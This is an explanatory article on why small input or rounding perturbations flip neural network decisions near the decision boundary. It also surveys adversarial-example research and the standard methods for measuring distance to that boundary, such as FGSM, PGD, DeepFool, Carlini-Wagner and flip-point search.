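# Why small numerical perturbations flip neural network decisions near the boundary, and how this is measured

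## What is a decision boundary, and when is an input close to one?

A decision boundary separates inputs to which a classifier gives different answers. Neural networks have such boundaries whether they sort photographs into categories or write text one word at a time. In both cases the network computes a score for every option, and the answer is the option with the highest score. Near a boundary the two highest scores are almost equal, so a very small change can reverse their order. An attacker can cause such a change by adjusting the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see. The computer can also cause one by rounding numbers as it calculates, because it stores them with limited precision. The geometry is the same for both kinds of change. Researchers in adversarial robustness have studied attacks since the early 2010s, and more recently researchers in reproducibility have studied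 rounding.

### From layers to logits

The input to a network is a list of numbers. For a greyscale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a typical network as a chain of layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's output, computes weighted sums of its entries and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The list that one layer passes to the next is its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

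The network finishes by computing one raw score, called a logit, for each option, so a network that recognises ten kinds of object produces ten logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the option with the highest logit is the network's answer.

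*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) points out that with two options, the probability depends only on the difference between their logits. A difference of 0 gives each option 50%. A difference of 0.03 gives the option with the larger logit 50.7%, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95%.

### Margin and distance

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a logit of 4.13 for "cat", 4.10 for "dog", and much lower logits for every other class. The decision margin g(x) of an input x is the highest logit minus the second highest, which is 0.03 here. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest logits are equal, so g(x) = 0. The answer flips when a different class has the highest logit, and an input's distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest change to the input that flips the answer.

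Researchers often use the word "margin" for both the decision margin and the distance to the boundary, which causes confusion. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) warn in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that "the two are very different". The decision margin is a gap between outputs, measured in logits, while the distance is the size of a change to the input, measured in units such as pixel brightness. One run of the network gives the margin exactly, but computing the exact distance is intractable for deep networks. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier training methods for using the margin as a substitute for the distance, because an input with a larger margin may still be nearer the boundary.

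### How the gradient links the two

The margin g(x) and the distance to the boundary are related by how steeply the margin changes as the input moves. For a function of one variable, this steepness is the slope. For an image, g has a slope for each pixel, which is the rate at which g changes when only that pixel changes. The list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇g(x). It points in the direction in which g rises fastest, and its length, ‖∇g(x)‖, is the steepness in that direction.

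Now add a small change δ to the input. To a first approximation,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ,

where the dot means: multiply each pixel's slope by that pixel's change, and add up the results. Among all changes of a given length, the one pointing straight against the gradient lowers g the most, by ‖∇g(x)‖ times the length of δ. The tie comes when this fall has used up the whole margin, which gives

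distance ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖.

By the same calculation, a walker 0.03 metres above sea level, on a slope that drops 3 metres per metre of horizontal travel, is 0.01 metres horizontally from the shore.

For a linear classifier, whose margin between two options is a single weighted sum, the slope is the same everywhere and the formula is exact. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use this case as the starting point for their method of finding nearby boundary points. Take an "image" of two pixels with brightness 0.5 and 0.4, and let the margin be

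g(x) = 1.8 × (first pixel) + 2.4 × (second pixel) − 1.83.

The weighted sum is 0.03 above the value at which the two options tie. Its gradient is (1.8, 2.4), which has length 3, so the distance to the boundary should be 0.03 / 3 = 0.01. We can check this by lowering the first pixel by 0.006 and the second by 0.008, a step of length 0.01 directly against the gradient. The weighted sum falls by 1.8 × 0.006 + 2.4 × 0.008 = 0.03, and the two options tie.

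A steeper gradient brings the boundary closer:

| Decision margin | Gradient length | Leader's probability (two options) | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3 | 50.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.03 | 300 | 50.7% | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 300 | 95% | 0.01 |

Multiplying every weight and the constant 1.83 in the two-pixel example by 100 turns the top row of the table into the bottom row. The probability rises from about 50% to 95%, but the boundary doesn't move, because the inputs that made the old sum zero also make the new one zero. An input can therefore have a confident score and still be close to the boundary. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes an input to a linear classifier as close to the boundary when its score is much smaller than the length of the weight vector.

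With more than two classes, the class with the second-highest score may not be the one with the nearest boundary. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 0.03 with a gradient of length 3, and leads "fox" by 1 with a gradient of length 300. The boundary with "dog" is 0.01 away, while the boundary with "fox" is only 0.0033 away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore divide the lead by the gradient's length for every rival class and take the smallest result.

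### How far the approximation holds

In a deep network the gradient changes from place to place, so the formula is only an estimate. It assumes that a short stretch of the boundary is nearly flat, a hypothesis that *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) traces to the early literature on adversarial examples. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) tests the estimate directly on ReLU networks. The experimenters took 200 test inputs on which two classifiers disagreed, moved along the gradient from each one, and recorded where the output reached zero. The estimate was typically accurate even for a network with 938 parameters, and more accurate for one with 6.4 million. The problems were small, with ten input numbers each, and the inputs already lay between the two classifiers' boundaries. The test therefore supports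 the formula for short steps but doesn't show how accurate it is over long ones.

A shortcut that takes less computation is to ignore the gradient and rank inputs by margin alone. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) tested this shortcut on image classifiers trained to resist attacks. For most of them, ranking by margin agreed well with ranking by estimated distance, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86 (1 would mean identical order), but two models did not follow this pattern. A small margin can therefore be a useful warning sign, but only in a model where this agreement has been checked. The paper also notes that in networks without such training, practically every input may lie close to the boundary, so ranking them is of little use.

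Distance also depends heavily on direction. *Neural Expansion* (2026) measures how far an input can move along a chosen line before its class changes, and proves a lower bound of the same form as above, roughly the margin divided by the network's sensitivity along that line. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, typically only 10 to 15 independent directions appreciably affected the last internal layer. In a small network for handwritten digits, training moved the boundary further away along the insensitive directions and closer along the most sensitive ones. An input can therefore be far from the boundary in nearly every direction and very close in a few, and its distance to the boundary is the shortest of these distances.

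### What counts as a small change to an image

So far "length" has meant the L2 norm, the ordinary length from Pythagoras' theorem, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The other common measure in this field is the L∞ ("L-infinity") norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. Changing one greyscale pixel from black to white has size 1 under both norms.

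The L∞ and L2 norms give different sizes when many pixels change. In a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, brightening all 784 of them by 0.01 gives an L∞ size of 0.01 and an L2 size of 0.28. Brightening just one pixel by 0.28 gives the same L2 size, but an L∞ size 28 times as large. An L∞ limit therefore lets every pixel change, but only by a small amount. An L2 limit caps the combined change, which an attacker can spread over many pixels or concentrate in one. Ngnawé and colleagues use an L∞ limit of 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Carlini and Wagner stress that no such norm perfectly measures how similar images look to people.

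The formula for the distance depends on the norm, so a distance is hard to interpret without knowing which norm was used. Under L∞, the most effective change moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its slope, so g falls by that amount times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. Elsayed and colleagues give the general rule, which divides the margin by the ordinary length of the gradient for L2 and by the sum of the absolute values of its components for L∞. In the two-pixel example, the L∞ distance is 0.03 / (1.8 + 2.4), or about 0.007.

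### Transformers and the choice of the next token

Most current language models, and many image classifiers, are transformers. A transformer first turns each piece of its input into a vector. The pieces are tokens (words or parts of words) for text and patches (small squares cut from the picture) for images. The transformer then keeps a running vector for each position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

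Each layer adds two things to the stream. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "it" can take up something from the noun it refers to, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write one layer as

new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output.

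After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the current position and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, which produces one logit per token. The models that Lombardo and colleagues studied have vocabularies of about 100,000 tokens, so choosing each token is a classification with that many options.

Text generation repeats this classification for each token. The model computes logits for the next token, a decoding rule selects a token, and that token is added to the text before the next step. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always selects the token with the highest logit. It involves no randomness, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes it as deterministic only when the weights, prompt and numerical environment are all fixed. Each step has its own margin and boundary. A flip at one step also changes the input to every later step, which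 does not happen in image classification.

Most of these choices are not close. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, van den Bosch (2026) compared two ways of running greedy decoding on Mistral-7B, an open language model, that would produce identical text in exact arithmetic. The median gap between the top two logits was 3.0, which makes the top token about 20 times as probable as the second. Wherever the two texts diverged, the gap was at most 0.023, which makes the top token at most about 2% more probable than the second.

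Distance must be adapted for text, because a word can't be changed by 0.01. But the vectors inside the model vary continuously, and Elsayed and colleagues show that the distance formula also works at any layer if one replaces the input with that layer's activation and takes the gradient with respect to it. The result is the size of the smallest change to the activation that would produce a tie.

### Changing the input and changing the arithmetic

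A perturbation can change the input x, as when an attacker alters pixels, or it can change the calculation that leads from x to the logits, as rounding does. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) separates these two effects in an experiment with 180 text classifiers. Some settings that look purely technical changed the input. For example, padding, the filler that makes the texts in a batch equally long, shifted the position number of every real word in some models. Such changes to the input altered labels across a wide range of confidence, whereas changes to the arithmetic alone altered labels only where the two leading classes were nearly tied.

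Suppose rounding moves no logit by more than ε. In the worst case, the highest logit falls by ε and another rises by ε, so the margin between them shrinks by 2ε. If the margin is larger than 2ε, the answer cannot flip. A margin of 0.03, for example, is safe as long as every logit moves by less than 0.015. With a smaller margin, the answer may still stay the same, for instance because both logits rise together.

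Whether an input is close to the boundary therefore depends on the kind of perturbation. For the input with a margin of 3 and a gradient of length 300, a well-aimed change of just over 0.01 to the pixels flips the answer, but rounding that shifts each logit by 0.02 cannot. For the input with a margin of 0.03 and a gradient of length 3, a well-aimed pixel change of the same size also flips the answer, and that much rounding could flip it too.

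## Why can a change too small to notice alter a network's answer?

Dividing the margin by the gradient's length gives the distance to the boundary, but it doesn't explain why trained networks have such steep gradients at ordinary photographs. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2013, and experiments have ruled out the simplest versions of most of them.

### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used optimisation to search for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They could make AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, answer "ostrich" for pictures of other things. They named the altered images adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional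 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper on a common type of image classifier, credits them with being the first to observe the effect empirically.

In tests on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, changes optimised to cause errors reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0%. These changes had a typical size of 0.06 per pixel, on a scale where black to white is 1. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right.

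Puzzlingly, the changes also worked on networks they were not designed for. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves and trained a separate network on each. Changes optimised against one network, then enlarged to a typical size of 0.1, caused the other to misclassify 43% of the digits. Random noise of the same size caused errors on 2.7%. The weakness therefore could not come only from how one network happened to be trained.

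Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets, which are very rare but scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, since a random point on the number line is almost never rational but always has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) objects that the comparison doesn't explain why training would create such pockets.

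### Many small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. A weighted sum of many inputs can change a lot when each input changes a little, so their explanation doesn't require isolated pockets of misclassified inputs.

Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, it contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that the decision margin is a weighted sum of these numbers, that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that we change every number by 1/255, a single brightness step. Each change moves the margin by only 0.01/255, or about 0.00004. But if we choose the sign of every change so that it lowers the margin, the total is

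150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

With two options, a margin of 5.9 gives the leading option a probability of 99.7%. Changing each number by one brightness step is enough to eliminate that margin.

Now suppose we choose each sign by tossing a coin. About half the changes raise the margin and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. What typically remains grows only with the square root of the number of terms:

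√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The aimed change moves the margin 388 times as far as the random one, although both have the same size under the L2 and L∞ norms. For random signs to move the margin by 5.9, each number would have to change by about 1.5, which is more than the full range from black to white. An attacker finds changes that random noise misses because the attacker uses the gradient to match every sign to its weight, and a random draw has practically no chance of doing so.

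Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed that random noise is weak by training two MNIST networks on noisy digits and then attacking them with aimed changes of 0.25 per pixel. The networks misclassified 86% and 90% of the digits. A similar network trained without noise misclassified 89%, so training on noise gave almost no protection. Rounding errors, like random noise, aren't aimed at a boundary, which helps explain why they flipped the text classifiers' labels only when the scores were nearly tied.

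The linear account also predicts that adversarial examples fill broad regions, because any large enough step roughly against the gradient should work. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit along one such direction in increasing steps and plotted its logits. The logits followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of step sizes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets.

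But real networks are not linear, even over short distances. A ReLU network divides its input space into many regions and is exactly linear only inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many of these regions. Attack directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account. It does falsify the strict version, which assumes that an image and its adversarial version share one linear region. It does not rule out a looser version, because the slope may change only slightly at each crossing, and the sum can then still build up much as in the example.

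### A boundary that lies close to the data

Tanay and Griffin objected that adding pixels increases the weighted sum as well as the effect of an aimed change, so the ratio between them stays the same. They tested this with linear classifiers that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Enlarging the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels multiplied the number of inputs by 51, but fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits still required a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, and the change looked just as conspicuous. A large number of inputs therefore explains why aimed changes have more effect than random ones, but not why the margin is so small compared with the effect of an aimed change.

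They also constructed a classification problem that used 10,000-pixel images and had no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. Changing its answer required shifting the right half past grey toward the other class's colour, which a person would also see as a change of class.

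One explanation is that real images occupy only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values. Training determines which side of the boundary the images fall on but puts little constraint on where the boundary runs outside that region. The boundary can therefore tilt until it lies almost parallel to the data and very close to them.

A case with two numbers per input shows the effect. Suppose every cat has the values (1, 0) and every dog has (−1, 0). A classifier with the score

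1 × (first number) + 0 × (second number)

separates them perfectly, and its boundary is at a distance of 1 from each. The score

1 × (first number) + 100 × (second number)

gives every cat and dog exactly the same value as before, since their second number is always 0. But the gradient is now 100 times as long, so the boundary is only 0.01 away. No test on ordinary cats and dogs could tell the two classifiers apart.

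Real data vary at least slightly in most directions, so tilting the boundary usually affects accuracy at least a little. Tanay and Griffin calculated that if the data vary a thousand times less in one direction than in another, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the class of only 0.2% of the inputs. The same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

In their experiments, overfitting, which means adjusting to accidents of the training set that don't recur in new data, made a classifier's boundary tilt. When they replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise and forced a linear classifier to fit every image, its boundary tilted by 97% of a right angle. Barely visible changes then flipped its answers. Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, kept the tilt to 3%. With the digits, weaker regularisation also led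 to a larger tilt and less visible attacks.

In one extreme case, the digits were first whitened, a standard preparation that rescales data so that every direction varies equally. The classifier still misclassified only 1.5% of new digits, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ flipped its answers. The boundary was so close that random changes flipped them too.

All these classifiers were linear. Because the attacks looked similar, Tanay and Griffin hypothesised that the findings extend to deep networks. They also noted that ordinary regularisation stops working when a classifier operates on something other than raw pixels.

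### Large random noise and small aimed changes

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, asked how a classifier can be accurate, resistant to large random noise and vulnerable to tiny aimed changes, all at once. They began with a single input at distance d from a flat boundary. If we move it to a random point within a ball of radius r around it, where r is at least d, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

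½ × (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2),

where n is the number of values in the input. For the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 photograph, noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary crosses it at most about once in ten million tries. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary counts, and in n dimensions that part is typically about 1/√n of the total length. This is the same square root that separated aimed from random changes in the linear example.

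In the next model, the data fall into two classes. Each class occupies a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the balls are 2d apart. The points can be distributed in any way within each ball, as long as they aren't too concentrated in one place. The classifier places a flat boundary halfway between the centres. When d is 0.05, it classifies nearly every point correctly, even though the balls overlap across 95% of their width. This is because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any given plane through its centre, so nearly every point is about 0.05 from the boundary.

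With 10,000 dimensions and points spread evenly through the balls, the theorems give these limits:

- The classifier makes at most about 2 errors in a million.
- An aimed change of length 0.1 can flip all but about 2 points in a million.
- A random change of up to that length flips fewer than 1 point in 30,000.

Tests with random noise miss this vulnerability only because there is a small but non-zero gap between the classes. Sutton and colleagues also analysed two half-balls placed with their flat faces together, so that points come arbitrarily close to the boundary. Random noise then flips a steady fraction of the points, however many dimensions there are.

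The theorems assume that images fill balls evenly, which real images don't. A more general version drops that assumption but still requires the boundary to be a gently warped plane. Sutton and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For every image that an aimed change could flip, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to a fixed multiple of the aimed change's length.

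| | CIFAR-10 (median over pairs) | ImageNet, ResNet50 network | ImageNet, VGG19 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 95.8% | 70.8% | 66.5% |
| Images that an aimed change flips | 90.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Of these, flipped by any random change up to 2 times as long | 0.2% | not tested | not tested |
| The same, up to 5 times as long | 2.6% | not tested | not tested |
| The same, up to 10 times as long | 40.6% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

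The pattern matches the theory, but the 40.6% figure does not fit a flat boundary. By the formula, random noise should flip at most 0.02% of the images with 2,000 tries per image. Either the attack failed to find the nearest boundary point for many images, or the boundary bends around them.

### Predictive features that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the content of the images is central, whereas none of the explanations above depends much on it. They define a feature as any quantity computed from an image, such as how furry it looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to the image. Standard training rewards only usefulness, so a network also learns features that are useful but fragile.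 An attacker can reverse these without changing anything a person would notice.

To test this, they built a training set in which only the fragile features matched the labels:

1. Take a training image, for instance of a dog, and choose another class at random, for instance "cat".
2. Change the image slightly, by optimisation, until an ordinary trained network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although it still looks like a dog to people.
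4. Repeat this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

The new network learned something useful from the small changes, which suggests they were not meaningless quirks of the original network. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, it classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, it classified 87.9% correctly, compared with 96.6%.

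The changes might also have added faint traces of the visible features, so Ilyas and colleagues ran a stricter version in which the new label depended on the old one. For example, every dog was relabelled "cat". A network that learned the visible shapes would call every real dog a cat and fail the test. The new networks still scored 43.7% and 64.4%, so the small changes must have contained information that holds for new photographs.

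This account also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images. The designs that learned most from those images were also the ones the original attacks fooled most often.

They accept that adversarial examples can also have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how common these are. Crawford and colleagues first repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, with similar results (62.0% and 33.4%). Then they optimised the changes to fool one network without changing the answers of others trained in the same way from different random starting weights. Networks trained on these altered images scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. Crawford and colleagues call these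 changes adversarial bugs because they exploit weaknesses specific to one network.

The proportion of bugs falls sharply as the change gets larger. To estimate it, Crawford and colleagues attacked a network in the ordinary way and measured how much the altered images shifted the average output of four sister networks. They compared this shift with the usual difference in that output between real images of the two classes. The shift was less than a tenth of that difference for 64% of successful attacks of 1/255 per pixel value, 40% at 3/255 and only 0.2% at 8/255. Many flips close to the boundary therefore come from quirks of the individual network, while larger attacks mostly manipulate features that other networks share.

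### The shape of the boundary near an image

Most of these explanations assume something about the boundary's shape, which researchers have recently begun to measure directly. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the boundary point closest to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They then searched for the closest point in a direction at right angles to the previous one, and repeated this for up to 50 directions. They then measured the distance along random combinations of these directions.

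The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and ever more slowly with each added direction. In normally trained networks, people could see the changes only beyond about the fiftieth direction. The boundary is therefore close to an image throughout a broad region, which supports Goodfellow and colleagues' view over the idea that these changes lie in scattered pockets. The search was approximate, so the boundary may be even closer than measured.

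These results also show that the boundary is not flat. A flat boundary has only one direction that leads straight to it, and a change at right angles to that direction never reaches it. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an image has at most nine boundaries with other classes. If all nine were flat, they could account for at most nine of the 50 directions. Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature directly and found that the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The curvature was much stronger in the directions an attacker would use than in random ones. This curvature may partly explain why large random noise flipped more CIFAR-10 images than the flat-boundary formula allows.

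The training method affected these distances and curvatures far more than the network's design or accuracy did. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to training, moved the boundary further away and made it flatter.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measured the boundary's volume, the high-dimensional equivalent of surface area. They drew random points and used a quick attack to check whether each one lay within a small fixed distance of the boundary. The share that did is roughly proportional to the boundary's volume, just as the paint needed for a thin coat is proportional to a wall's area. In convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, a smaller boundary was associated with higher accuracy on new images. In fully connected networks, which lack this built-in structure for images,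 the relationship varied by task.

That result is about accuracy. Burfitt and colleagues did not test whether a smaller boundary is also further from the images, and it need not be. In the example with cats and dogs, both boundaries are straight lines, but one is a hundred times closer to the data.

### Which explanations fit together

High-dimensional sums explain why aimed changes flip a network's answer more easily than random changes of the same size. They don't explain why the boundary is close, so they are compatible with both tilted boundaries and fragile features, which are possible reasons for that closeness.

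Tilting and reliance on fragile features can be the same thing. Suppose two measurements vary independently and follow bell curves within each class. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Used alone, the first gives the right answer 84% of the time and the second 98%. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average for cats divided by its squared standard deviation, which gives weights of 1 and 200. The average cat is 0.025 from this classifier's boundary, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses the first measurement alone. The boundary has tilted along a direction in which the data hardly vary, and the tilt has made the classifier more accurate. Tanay and Griffin allow for this case, although they suspected that the attacks on deep networks came from overfitting.

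The relabelling experiments show that overfitting can't be the whole explanation. If the fragile directions reflected only accidents of the training set, the new networks could not have classified 63.3% of unseen photographs correctly. Fragile features can't be the whole explanation either, because new networks learned almost nothing from the attacks that fooled only one network.

A further experiment by Crawford and colleagues suggests that these two weaknesses have separate causes. They trained networks with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours weights that can shift slightly with little effect on the network's performance. Among successful attacks of 3/255, the method cut the share of bugs from 40% to 16%. But the smallest change that altered predictive features still had an average L2 length of 0.38.

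## How is the distance to the boundary measured?

No practical formula gives the exact distance from an image to the boundary of a deep network, so researchers use optimisation to search for the smallest change that flips the network's decision. Many well-known attacks instead fix the size of the change in advance and look for the most damaging change of that size. This can show that a flip is possible within the limit, but not how small a change would have been enough.

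### Attacks with a fixed budget

Researchers call the limit on the perturbation's size the budget, written ε. Within this budget, the attacker tries to raise the loss, the measure of error that training lowers. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. It is close to 0 when the network is confident and right, and grows as that probability falls.

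The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It computes the slope of the loss for every pixel and moves each pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇loss(x)).

In the two-pixel example, the input (0.5, 0.4) has a margin of 0.03 and an L∞ distance of about 0.007. With a budget of 0.05, FGSM lowers both pixels by 0.05. The weighted sum falls by 0.05 × (1.8 + 2.4) = 0.21, which flips the answer. The change is seven times as large as necessary because FGSM always uses the whole budget.

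Projected gradient descent (PGD), which *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) describes as a simple refinement of FGSM, takes many smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each step and moves the image back inside the budget if the step took it outside. PGD therefore handles a changing gradient better than FGSM does. It still does not stop at the boundary, because the loss keeps rising on the other side.

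Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, show that the result of a fixed-budget attack can be a misleading measure of distance. They attacked a picture of a ship with an L2 budget of 0.5, which produced an image classified as a plane at a distance of 0.494. The closest boundary point they could find was only 0.178 away. Another image was 2.14 from its closest known boundary point, so an attack with a budget of 0.5 would probably have failed and revealed nothing about the actual distance. One can repeat the attack with many budgets and note the smallest that works, but methods designed to minimise the change are more direct.

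### DeepFool

DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the formula "margin divided by gradient length" repeatedly. At each point it pretends that the network is linear, jumps to where the boundary would then be, and computes a new gradient there. The jump is

step = −(g / ‖∇g‖²) · ∇g,

which has length g/‖∇g‖ and points straight against the gradient.

Take a two-pixel classifier with a curved boundary, whose margin is

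g = 3 × (first pixel)² + 4 × (second pixel) − 2.1.

At the input (0.5, 0.4), the margin is 0.25. The slope is 6 × 0.5 = 3 for the first pixel and 4 for the second, so the gradient has length 5. The linear estimate of the distance is 0.25 / 5 = 0.05, and the step is (−0.03, −0.04). At the new point, (0.47, 0.36), the margin is 0.0027. It would be zero if the classifier were linear, but the boundary curves away slightly. A second step, of length 0.0006, reduces the margin to less than a millionth.

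The answer still hasn't flipped, because in this example each step stops just short of the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues deal with this by enlarging the total change by 2% at the end. Before that enlargement, the total change here is 0.0506 long, and the true distance to the boundary is 0.0505.

With more than two classes, DeepFool compares the rival classes at every step and moves the input toward the boundary that seems nearest. It usually needs only a few steps. But it stops as soon as the predicted class changes, without checking whether a closer boundary point lies in another direction, so it does not guarantee the smallest change.

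In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times smaller than FGSM's, and on two ImageNet networks they were 13 and 25 times smaller. The comparison is somewhat unfavorable to FGSM because it measured L2 length, although FGSM is designed for L∞, and because it used the same size of FGSM perturbation for every image in a dataset, large enough to flip the network's decision on 90% of them.

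### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner combine the size of the change and the requirement to flip in a single quantity. For a chosen wrong class, called the target, they minimise

‖δ‖² + c · max(highest other logit − target's logit, 0),

where both logits are those of the altered image x + δ. The second term is a penalty that disappears once the target has the highest logit. The constant c sets how much the penalty counts relative to the size of the change.

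The linear two-pixel example shows why c matters. A change of length d straight against the gradient leaves a margin of 0.03 − 3d, so while the margin is positive, the quantity to minimise is d² + c × (0.03 − 3d). If c is 0.004, the minimum is at d = 0.006, where the margin is still 0.012, so the answer doesn't flip. Once c reaches about 0.0067, the minimum is at d = 0.01, exactly on the boundary.

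A larger c would do no harm in this simple case, but in a deep network it makes the first steps of the search move quickly towards the target class, almost regardless of distance, and the search often ends at a more distant point. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each. On MNIST, the size of the change found with the smallest successful c was within 5% of that found with the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

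To find the distance to the nearest boundary with any class, researchers run the attack for every wrong class and keep the smallest change. The search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so they restart it from several random points near the image.

The search treats brightness as continuous, but an image file allows only 256 levels, and the changes can be so small that rounding to the nearest level undoes a flip. Carlini and Wagner restore the flip by adjusting one pixel value at a time. In one case, they made an ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel value, the smallest change an image file can record.

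### The closest flip point

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both look for an input on the far side of the boundary. Strictly speaking, there is no closest input with a different answer, because one can always find another slightly nearer the boundary. Yousefzadeh and O’Leary avoid this by searching for a point on the boundary itself, which they call a flip point. For an image x and a rival class, they minimise the distance from x to another point under two conditions:

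- At that point, the network gives the original class and the rival class equal scores.
- No other class scores higher.

In practice the scores are equal only to within the precision of the calculation, which matters if an attacker exploits rounding. Like the other methods, the search can also miss the best solution. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tried several optimisation programs and found that they almost always converged to the same point. One type of program found a closer point for fewer than 5% of images.

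They used these points to test the linear estimate of the distance. Their 12-layer network told ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers computed from each image as input. For images within 0.01 of the boundary, the estimate was too small by a factor of about 2. For more distant images, it was sometimes too small by a factor of 20 or more. These errors are much larger than in the earlier test on ReLU networks, where the steps were short and the inputs had only ten numbers.

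The gradient's direction was more useful than the estimated length. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed that direction until the answer flipped, they travelled on average only 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point. For 7% of the images, however, the line left the range of valid pixel values before it reached the boundary.

### Searches that see only the answer

All the methods so far need gradients. Someone who can only submit images and read the answers can still locate the boundary by binary search. They start with one image that the network calls "cat" and another that it calls "dog", and submit the image halfway between them. If the answer is "cat", the line between the two images crosses the boundary in the half nearer the dog. Otherwise, it crosses in the half nearer the cat. They then repeat the test on that half, and each test halves the remaining distance. If the two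 images are 10 apart, 20 tests locate a crossing to within 0.00001.

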